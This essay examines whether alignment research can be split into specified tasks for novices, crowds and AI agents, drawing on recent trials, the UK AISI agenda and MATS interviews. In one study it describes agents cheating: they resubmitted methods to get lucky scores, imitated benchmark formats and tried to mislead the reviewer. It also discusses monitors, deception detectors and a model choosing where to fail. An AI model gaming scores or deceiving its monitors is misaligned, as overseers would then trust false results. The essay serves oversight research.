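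New posts would accomplish little if promotion committees kept judging candidates by the number of papers they led. Evaluation is beginning to change, according to *Changing how we evaluate research is difficult, but not impossible*. The University of California, Irvine, for example, has guidance on how researchers should describe their part in team science and how evaluators should assess it. A separate proposal would assign credit for individual figures, so that an electron microscopist listed seventh of twelve authors could point to a specific contribution.

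## Trials that gave specified research tasks to novices, strangers and AI agents

Most teams choose how to divide their work, so comparing them can't show what would happen if a lab head wrote a task down and gave it to an outsider. Several groups have tested this by giving research tasks to students they had never met, to strangers on the internet, and to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

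A successful trial of this kind shows that someone could specify the task and score the result. How much it shows about the worker depends on what the organizers did. If they picked the question, built the test of success and corrected the project's course every week, they may have done most of the conceptual work.

### A laboratory open to anyone

*Crowd Research* (Vaish, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a two-year attempt to run university research projects that anyone could join. More than 1,500 people from 62 countries took part, 74% of them from universities outside the world's top 500. Four professors led three projects: a new online marketplace for paid crowd work, a way to combine human and machine image classification, and a very large experiment on the "wisdom of crowds". Each professor had two assistants who helped for a few hours a week.

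The professors chose the initial ideas, and each week the lab head set one or more goals, called milestones, that took five to ten hours. A milestone could be interviewing crowd workers, proposing an experimental design or programming an algorithm from an earlier week. Participants had about six days to finish, alone or in teams. They then spent a day commenting and voting on one another's submissions, so the lab head and assistants had to read only the most promising ones. The week ended with a live video meeting where people with highly rated submissions explained their ideas and the lab head discussed what to do next.

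At first the organizers offered only one milestone a week, and some participants waited weeks for one that suited their skills. The organizers then began to offer several at once, such as mock-ups for designers and server code for engineers. They also tried anonymous reviews, found them needlessly negative, and replaced them with signed comments.

No lab head could see what each participant had done, so participants allocated credits to one another. An algorithm treated the credits as a network and determined the author order for papers by ranking people by how central they were. In many such methods, including the PageRank algorithm that Google used to rank web pages, credit counts for more when it comes from someone who has received a lot of it. If two participants each received 100 credits, one from an engineer whom many others had credited and the other from someone whom nobody had credited,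 the first would rank higher.

The crowd published papers at UIST and CSCW, two leading computer science conferences. Some participants later studied at universities such as Stanford and MIT, with recommendation letters from the lab heads. But there was no comparison group. The lab heads might have published just as much with a handful of graduate students, and people who volunteer for unpaid research and stick with it are probably more capable or more determined than most novices.

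The trial is still good evidence that novices can contribute to open-ended research when an experienced person keeps turning it into week-long tasks. It is much weaker evidence that they could do without that person, because the votes reduced the professors' reading but the professors still decided what everyone worked on next.

### Fixed plans and shifting goals

Most crowdsourcing leaves out this weekly correction. An organizer divides a job into small pieces at the start, and software sends each piece to a worker. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues write in *Flash Organizations* that such workflows suit only goals "so simple and modular that their path can be entirely pre-defined".

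In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) followed 22 workers in six teams, each using a workflow to build a web application whose parts depended on one another. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when they needed to. For example, a developer might discover after the design stage that a page can't work on a phone. The developer can then build the flawed page or ignore the workflow.

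Six teams are a small sample, and web development isn't research. But von Hippel described the same difficulty for firms that divide a design before they know where problems will arise, and research plans probably change at least as often as website plans.

Valentine and colleagues' solution was to organize crowds into roles, teams and hierarchies that could change during the project. This allows more complex work, but it also brings back managers, which is a drawback for a group that hopes to save its senior people's time.

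In slides for a talk, Bernstein (2017) quotes the legal scholar Yochai Benkler on what limits work by large groups of volunteers. Benkler thought that a project's total size and complexity matter less than whether it splits into modules, how small the modules are, and how much effort it takes to combine them. Much of that effort goes into checking, because someone has to decide whether a stranger's piece is good enough to use.

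### A proof checker in place of a supervisor

In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao invited anyone online to help with a large set of small questions in algebra. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports the outcome. The project concerned 4,694 simple equations about an operation that combines two elements into one. One of them is the commutative law, $xy = yx$. For each ordered pair of equations, the question was whether every operation that obeys one must also obey the other. That makes

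$$4{,}694 \times 4{,}693 = 22{,}028{,}942$$

questions, and the project answered all of them. About 37% of the implications were true.

Each question had an exact statement that a contributor could settle with a proof or a counterexample. Contributors submitted their answers in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean applied the same check to a stranger's proof as to Tao's, so the organizers didn't have to trust or supervise contributors. They could also accept proofs from other software on the same terms.

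One person's proof could also settle many other questions, because if equation A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. A new proof could make some of the remaining work unnecessary, but it could not force anyone to redo finished work, as a colleague's new result can in most projects.

Tao and the other organizers had already done an important part of the research by choosing a problem that splits into millions of exact questions. Computer searches and general methods could settle most of these, but the hardest needed new constructions, which people still had to work out together. Lean can show that a proposed construction fails, but it doesn't generate a better one.

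A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so a person still has to make sure that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. This was easy for short equations but would be much harder for a claim such as "this model is honest". The checker is also a program that could contain mistakes, and the project's paper cites work on verifying Lean's own checker.

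Even when collaborators don't need to trust one another, a newcomer still needs the skill to find a proof and write it in Lean. Polymath, an earlier series of online mathematics collaborations, was also open to anyone, but Vaish and colleagues report that nearly all its participants were professors or PhD students, and 86% had already published papers.

### AI agents with a benchmark to improve

Many questions in alignment research have benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring, though few have answers that a proof checker can confirm. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could use benchmarks to find training methods that make models behave better.

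They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, they picked a small open model and three to five benchmarks, and wrote a briefing that defined the failure, gave the model's current scores and listed the rules. For example, the agents could not copy behavior from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks' questions.

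After that, no one directed the agents. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same steps:

1. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
2. It submitted the code to an automated monitor, which could reject it for breaking the rules.
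3. It trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. It sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring, then posted the result where the other agents could see it.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Each benchmark measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, so raising a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

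The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they usually reduced bad behavior in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Much of this success depended on the organizers' choice of tests. When agents tried to improve their scores on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. Before the agents started, people had done the conceptual work of assembling several benchmarks that test a failure in different ways.

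Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, with all ten failures scored together. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best result on an automated audit was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only those ten failures, while the released model's training had broader aims.

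### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The group produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored them.

For all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

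Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure and could learn from each one, while the researchers supplied about four ideas per failure and never saw a score. Picking the best of many noisy scores also favors the side with more attempts. If the scores differed only by random noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of four about one. Averaging each human idea over three training runs also reduced the noise in its score. The hidden benchmark shows that the agents' methods improved on the untrained models, but not how much of their lead over the human ideas was luck.

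Money explains less of the difference. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the cost of the chips, and could test 150 ideas. One researcher's eight hours on a single idea cost up to $1,200.

Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When each attempt takes half an hour and gives a clear score, a good starting idea may not matter much because the agents soon find another. It could matter far more in a project where each attempt takes a month.

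The results don't show that junior researchers would succeed at these tasks. None of the 28 was a novice, and no person could try something, see the score and try again, as the agents could. A fair test would give junior researchers the same briefing, scoring program and computing time. They might beat the experts' one-shot ideas just because they could learn from feedback, but still do worse than the agents because no one can read a large literature and program dozens of training methods in two days.

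### Checking for cheating

A benchmark is easier to game than a proof checker because a score can rise without any real improvement in behavior. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the hidden benchmark's data where the agents couldn't reach it. They also used one monitor to check the code for rule violations and another to compare the code with the agent's written description. The agents had to finalize that description before seeing any results.

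After the runs, another monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 from the reported results.

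The true rate could be higher, since the 2.4% includes only cases the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the code monitor and confirmed the suspected cases, so the checks may miss the same problems the agents miss. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The automatic checks replaced daily supervision, but people still had to anticipate the likely shortcuts and block them. That effort is easier to justify for a task that agents will attempt 150 times than for one that a student will do once.

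### Choosing experiments and running them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates conceptual from technical work much more strictly than most laboratories do. A "Researcher" decides which experiments to run and interprets the results but can't write or run experiment code. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, turns the Researcher's descriptions into code, runs the experiments and reports back. The Researcher can be a person or an AI model, and the Coder isn't told which.

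Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks about building AI systems, such as choosing training data and predicting human preferences. A program scored each submission on data that the Researcher never saw. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours overall. No one gave the Researcher scientific guidance during an attempt, but automated monitors enforced the rules.

They also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They measured the models against the best expert attempt at each task.

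The main measure compares how much computing two Researchers need to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed}}{\text{computing time the model needed}}$$

If the expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It was more efficient than the best experts, but by an uncertain margin because results varied widely between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123.

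Each task also took about 30 hours to design and build, which would cost roughly $3,600 at the experts' hourly rate, or as much as 13 attempts by Opus 5.5. An ordinary research task would be cheaper to write because, unlike a benchmark task, it wouldn't need to be new to every model. Even so, specifying a task can cost more than having an agent carry it out.

Jaffe and Sherburn also changed two parts of the setup. They used all eight tasks to test whether separating the Researcher from the Coder made a difference, and four to test whether models could manage without knowing how the program would score them.

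| Model and condition | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 chooses experiments, a separate Coder runs them | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Opus 4.8 does both | 0.80 | 0.38–1.80 |
| Opus 5.0, scoring known | 1.12 | 0.64–1.85 |
| Opus 5.0, scoring hidden | 0.54 | 0.23–1.34 |
| Opus 4.5, scoring known | 0.14 | 0.06–0.28 |
| Opus 4.5, scoring hidden | 0.057 | 0.021–0.16 |

Splitting the work made no detectable difference to the results, but it nearly doubled the cost of running the models, from $101 to $190 per attempt. Part of the extra cost paid for the monitors and for a helper that answered questions about the Coder's progress. This is a rare direct measurement of coordination cost, since the same model did the same tasks with and without a handoff. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the model that did both jobs used a higher reasoning setting than the Coder did.)

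Handoffs between people could work less well than this one. Opus 4.8 was both the Researcher and the Coder, so the two had the same background knowledge and probably understood instructions in similar ways. A professor and a new student have much less in common, and more of what the professor knows may be hard to write down.

Hiding the scoring method cut the multiplier by about half for both models. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts never tried these versions of the tasks. But the estimates suggest how much an organizer contributes by writing a clear test of success. Without one, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it guessed were similar to the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly.

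The models also succeeded without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, and 72% of them combined existing methods without changing them. Combining existing methods skillfully was therefore enough for these tasks, so a good score doesn't show that a model or a person could solve a problem that needs a new idea.

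The strongest experts were better than the models at telling real improvements from random variation. They used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

### Judging proposals without a score

In TasteVal the organizers had already chosen the problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested an earlier step, deciding which research proposal is worth pursuing. No program can score that decision, so they used the opinions of experienced researchers.

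In one trial, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another, colleagues shared that preference only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments that a researcher was strongly confident about, but stayed near chance for the rest. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

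To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and rated them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only just better than chance, and the other models were no better.

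Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Greater general ability therefore doesn't seem to guarantee agreement with researchers.

The lowest score was about 41%. A score below 50% can be chance, but it can also mean that a model consistently favors a quality the researchers don't value. Fable 5's results illustrate how this could happen. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' scores on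 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers *TASTE* compared with models could talk to one another, unlike the models. One of the study's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is very little for a decision that could commit someone to months of work.

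The low initial agreement reflects the task more than the models. If experienced researchers can barely agree on which proposal is better, a lab head can't write down a test of success for a junior colleague to apply, and a second opinion is a weak check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if agents never sabotage the work, their research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. It argues that this is likely, because important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise.

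The researchers' preferences could also be wrong. Baig and colleagues scored models by how well they predicted those preferences, but did not carry out the proposals. Carrying out a sample of the benchmark's 50 proposals, including some that the researchers rated poorly, could show whether the researchers' judgment predicts useful research. This would take months and the results might still be disputed, which is a large part of why it is so hard to turn choosing research directions into a specified task.

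## Whether alignment research can be carved into specified tasks

Alignment research asks how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and remain under human control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Researchers therefore also have to think about systems that no one has built.

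Much alignment research is empirical, meaning that researchers train or test an existing model and see what it does. In one experiment, training language models to write insecure code made them notably misaligned. Other researchers study what could go wrong with future systems and what would count as a solution. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) calls research conceptual if people have to judge it by thinking and arguing alone, because no experiment or proof can settle it in time.

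Conceptual research in this sense differs from conceptual work, which is part of every project. Einstein did a great deal of conceptual work to develop relativity, but Carlsmith doesn't count the theory as conceptual research because other physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Similarly, an alignment experiment is empirical research, but someone still has to do its conceptual work.

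### Lists of open problems

A simple way to divide a field's work among strangers is to publish a list of questions. Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) did this for research on the computations inside neural networks. Its topics included very small language models, networks that learn simple algorithms, and circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a computation. A newcomer could pick a problem from the list instead of having to find one that was both unsolved and small enough to attempt.

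A reader then made a *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* so that people could sort the problems by difficulty, avoid repeating one another's work and find collaborators. A public tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has columns for finished work, work in progress, and people who want collaborators or mentors. With only a list of problems, two strangers can pick the same one without knowing it, and someone with a clear question may still need help when the results make no sense.

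Many research questions also have a clear goal but no clear test of success. If someone asks which parts of a network do addition, an experienced researcher may still have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept an answer.

### A safety argument in pieces

In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI starts from a safety claim instead of a field's open questions. It proposes sketching a safety case, which is the argument a developer would need to make to show that a system is safe, and looking for gaps in it. It hopes to turn many of these gaps into well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, and to fund specialists who don't yet work on alignment.

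The agenda's main example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue about an answer in a game that honest answers should win. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well.
3. The systems will behave similarly after deployment.
4. It is safe enough for the systems to be correct most of the time.

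Different specialists can work on the problems these claims raise. Complexity theorists can study the second claim. One known obstacle there is that a dishonest debater may quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. Interpretability researchers can look for inputs that would make an apparently well-behaved model misbehave. Meanwhile, people working on debate can continue with their own part on the assumption that this search will succeed.

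UK AISI calls most of these questions "parallelizable and modular" and thinks existing problems could occupy about ten times as many theorists. But it says that many of the problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on, and the connections between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot.

Even when specialists can solve the pieces separately, someone has to fit them together. The fourth claim shows how this can go wrong. Learning theory can often guarantee that a system is correct except in a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is 0.1%, a system that answers 10,000 questions will get about ten wrong. Ten random mistakes might do little harm, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where to fail. All ten could then be about whether the next model is safe. A theorist could prove exactly what was specified and still not give the developer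 the guarantee required for the safety case.

The safety case also needs all four claims to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%. Working on them in parallel would give an answer sooner but wouldn't improve those odds. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) hopes that many of the subproblems would remain important if another method replaced debate, so the work would not all depend on debate.

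Making a vague problem precise can also change it. One reader of the agenda doubted that "systematic human error" was a small enough subproblem, because a detailed account of human error could grow as large as the alignment problem. UK AISI replied with a narrower version, which is to find a form of debate that detects when human errors could change the answer, assuming that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions. A theorist can work on that, but someone who understands the larger problem has to judge whether the assumption is realistic.

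UK AISI and its partners have since funded a first group of 60 projects through the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total. Individual grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and UK AISI offered grantees help shaping their projects and an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. Its problem descriptions, such as those in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, begin with a summary for outsiders. The descriptions are more detailed for some areas, largely because UK AISI and its collaborators had already worked on those areas. Experienced researchers therefore have to spend time on a problem before they can hand it to anyone else.

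The grants are better evidence that outsiders can work on alignment problems than that novices can. A complexity theorist may be new to alignment but have 20 years of practice at proving theorems. A grant also shows only that the funders thought a problem was worth attempting, not that anyone has solved it.

### Projects scoped by mentors

Fellowships are closer to the case of a junior researcher with a specified task. MATS, one of the main programs, matches early-career researchers with mentors for a ten-week research phase. To learn which skills the field needed, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a username) interviewed 31 researchers, funders and other experts in 2024. They describe three types of people:

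- Connectors develop original ideas about alignment and use them to decide which experiments matter.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each result, often within someone else's research direction.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects and by communicating.

Demand for them depended on the type of organization.

| Organization | Most wanted | Next |
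|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Most small organizations had formed around one connector's ideas and didn't want a second connector. Conceptual work still matters, because one person's ideas can give ten others enough to work on. The need for amplifiers became strong as organizations approached 20 people, which fits the theory that coordination takes more effort as teams grow.

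The most valued iterators did much more than carry out instructions, so the demand for iterators supports dividing the work into specified tasks less than it seems to. The large companies had a backlog of experiments to run, and also questions that no one had yet turned into experiments. They wanted experienced iterators who could go from one result to the next experiment without writing a formal plan.

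According to yams and colleagues, a technically able person with a problem to solve and a supportive community can become a useful iterator fairly quickly. But MATS finds it more reliable to select people who are already "90 percent of the way there" than to train even fast learners from scratch, so a good project by a MATS fellow is weak evidence of what an ordinary novice could do.

It is also hard to tell how much of a project the mentor defined. In a follow-up based on 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS reports that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision. Two fellows could produce equally good papers even if one chose the experiments and the other got them from the mentor. Some of the organizations wanted mentors to evaluate each fellow on a standard form, covering independence and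 research taste, meaning the ability to recognize promising directions and set priorities. The follow-up summarizes impressions from interviews and does not measure fellows' output or the hours mentors spent on it.

The people MATS interviewed described senior supervisors as a major bottleneck. Specified tasks would relieve that bottleneck only if they saved supervisors more time than it took to write the specifications and check the results. Suppose a lead has 12 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs three, so the lead can supervise four. If clear specifications reduced this to one hour each, the lead could supervise 12. But if writing the specifications and checking the results took eight hours a week, the lead would have four hours left and could still supervise only four.

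MATS also reports that most of the technical organizations expect connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. Organizations expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution over two to five years. These forecasts come from people who hire, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. About 18 months after the 2024 interviews, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more amplifiers was the "low hanging fruit" of building the field. If supervision is the bottleneck, project managers could help by taking over the parts that don't require research taste.

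### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even if a field had enough supervisors, some research might not go any faster with more people. Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022) illustrates this with an invented example in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into 180 pieces that take one person five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people help. If $N$ people work on the short pieces while four others work on the long ones, the number of years needed is

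$$T = \max\left(25,\; 5\left\lceil \frac{180}{N} \right\rceil\right)$$

where $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. With 18 people on the short pieces, the job takes 50 years, and with 36 it takes 25. With 180, they finish the short pieces in five years, then wait another 20 for the rest.

Soares thinks many people can observe AI systems' behavior in parallel, but that new theories of minds and goals need long, uninterrupted thought, as Einstein's general relativity did. Much current alignment research falls between these two kinds of work. The argument against relying on more people has three premises: alignment needs a theory of this kind, developing it will take longer than the time available, and extra people can't speed it up.

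One reply to the first premise is that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, while engineering is much easier to divide. A defender of Soares answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because no one knows what a solution would involve even in principle. The defender added that once someone invents a framework, many engineers could work within it in parallel. This resembles von Hippel's advice to divide a novel project only as its problems become clear. Another commenter suggested that a practical craft of alignment might be enough for roughly human-level AI, and that this AI could then help align more advanced systems. In that case, the 25-year theory might not have to come first.

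The second premise depends on how fast people can do the theory and how soon powerful AI arrives. Carlsmith points out that human researchers are slow compared with advanced AIs, so a sequence that would take a person 25 years might take an AI much less time. That would weaken Soares's argument, but it wouldn't help a group that planned to hire juniors, because it makes each researcher faster instead of adding more of them.

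The third premise is strongest when everyone knows which problem needs the long effort. If no one knows, parallel research can help find it. Suppose 20 people each pursue a different theory for 25 years, and each theory has an independent 10% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, compared with 10% for one person, though the work still takes 25 years.

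Better tools can sometimes shorten work that must be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of improving a robot factory through several rounds of changes and tests. More staff can't eliminate those rounds, but an accurate simulator might let people test many changes at once. Cheap small models could do something similar for empirical alignment research. Theory has no obvious equivalent, and *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* asks readers to suggest one.

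### Delegating a problem that no one understands

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink. Wentworth thinks people who outsource alignment research will be in the client's position. They won't know what to ask for or be able to tell a real expert from a confident fool. Worst of all, they may not notice when the work has failed, and then they can't correct it by trying again.

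Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. Researchers inspect the model and find no plan to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. But the model has only predicted what text would usually follow such a question. The researchers may have done exactly what their boss asked by looking for deception, but the boss was wrong to think that its absence made the answer reliable.

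A reply to Wentworth argues that it is usually easier to check an idea than to come up with it. If people could never recognize a good idea they could not have had themselves, even someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone. The reply accepts that a reckless AI company could still misuse its own system's advice, and recommends moving slowly and examining each proposal at length.

Wentworth was writing about AI, but the argument also applies to people. It matters little when a lead gives a junior a task the lead has done many times, because the lead knows what a good result looks like. It matters more when UK AISI gives a problem to a complexity theorist. The institute can have other experts check the proof, but it has to decide for itself whether the theorem's assumptions fit real AI systems. If a lead asks a junior to work out what would make a superhuman AI trustworthy, neither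 is an expert, because no one has tested a solution.

Wentworth advises learning more about alignment before delegating it, and he expects even partial understanding to help. For a research group, this is a reason to let junior researchers see whole projects, because someone who has only labeled data will be bad at assigning the work later.

### Research that only argument can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it.

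| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A score improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden goal |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out how future systems could become dangerous |

A lead can usually write a test of success for the first kind of task, and the 2026 trials with AI agents mostly used tasks like this. Normal science requires more judgment, but Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating it. Researchers also have better access to an AI model's behavior and internal workings than neuroscientists have to a brain's, and they can run many experiments quickly.

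Conceptual research is harder to evaluate. Experts in philosophy and the study of the future can disagree for decades, and Carlsmith expects the same difficulty in parts of alignment. Safety researchers in the *TASTE* trial also disagreed at first. Without agreement, a lead cannot give a junior researcher a test of success.

How much this limits the division of labor depends on how much conceptual research alignment needs. Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will require such research, but is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI capable of top-level alignment research mainly through experiments like today's. That AI could then help with the rest. Someone who thinks even building that AI requires major new concepts should be much less hopeful about expanding the field through specified tasks.

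One commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed and found very different numbers. More measurements might not help until someone worked out what each number represented. Carlsmith's categories allow for this, because they describe how people check research, not how much thought it takes. But the objection still matters for dividing up a project, because a lead can't assume that an empirical project is mostly technical work.

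Carlsmith also suggests turning part of the evaluation problem into experiments. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people find them. A junior researcher could run that study with a clear measure of success, since the researchers would know where the mistakes were. The study could show which methods of checking arguments deserve trust, though it wouldn't settle any philosophical question.

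The boundary between conceptual and empirical research also moves as AI systems become more capable. Researchers can now test ideas about deception and oversight that were once only theoretical. A lead who can't specify a problem this year may be able to once a model shows the behavior in question.

### Judgment calls inside clear tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is a more pessimistic analysis by four UK AISI researchers. They call a task crisp if people can verify success and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about it. They worry that many tasks only look crisp. In red teaming, for example, a tester tries to provoke bad behavior from a model. The tester has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the situation, what the model's response means and how to present the results. A specification such as "test the model in 500 situations" leaves all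 of these choices open.

Small choices can ruin such a test. The paper describes a hypothetical AI agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a lead might not think to forbid it or check for it. Novices probably make more familiar mistakes, which experienced colleagues know to look for.

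Combining the results is harder still. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all five only 0.032% of the time. But if all five share the same flaw, it could pass all of them 20% of the time. Then, even if five juniors each did a test correctly, a lead who assumed the tests were independent would be far too confident in the combined result. So the lead has to know how each person did the work as well as what they found.

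Other sciences have this problem too, but later experiments usually expose their mistakes. The UK AISI researchers argue that alignment can't rely on later correction, because the first sign of an error could be the release of a dangerous system. Their argument is strongest for the final decision about whether a system is safe. A mistake in an early experiment on a small model does much less harm, and there is usually time for someone else to find it. A group could therefore delegate early experiments more freely than the work that produces evidence for a release decision.

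The 2026 paper's pessimism conflicts with the institute's 2025 agenda less than it may seem. A mathematician can prove a theorem about debate without knowing how the whole safety case fits together, and the later paper is mainly about deciding what such results imply for a real system. Carlsmith also thinks that assembling the evidence is partly conceptual, but is more hopeful that it can be done without major new ideas.

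### An illustration: testing a deception detector

In a hypothetical project, a team has a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers that seem deceptive. The lead wants to know whether the detector is good enough to monitor a model that the public uses, and splits the project into six tasks.

| Task | Can the lead define success beforehand? | What must return to the lead? | Could a junior finish it alone? |
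|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define deception and decide how well the detector must work | No, because this sets the standard for the other tasks | Borderline cases and objections from the team | No |
| 2. Create situations that produce honest and deceptive answers | Partly. The lead can set the number and variety, but may not know whether the model is deceiving or just mistaken | The first 20 situations, and any unclear ones after that | Mostly, once the lead has approved the first 20 |
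| 3. Label 1,000 answers | Yes. Two people must agree on at least 90%, and match the lead's labels on a small test set | Answers that the written guide doesn't cover | Yes |
| 4. Run the detector and calculate its error rates | Yes. The code must reproduce a known result and use answers that no one used to build the detector | Results that look too good or too bad | Yes |
| 5. Look for shortcuts and ways to fool the detector | Partly. Finding a weakness is a clear success, but finding none may mean only that the search was poor | Every weakness, and the decision about when to stop | Individual tests, but not the whole task |
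| 6. Decide what the results mean and what to claim | No | All the results, including failed tests | No, though a junior could write a draft |

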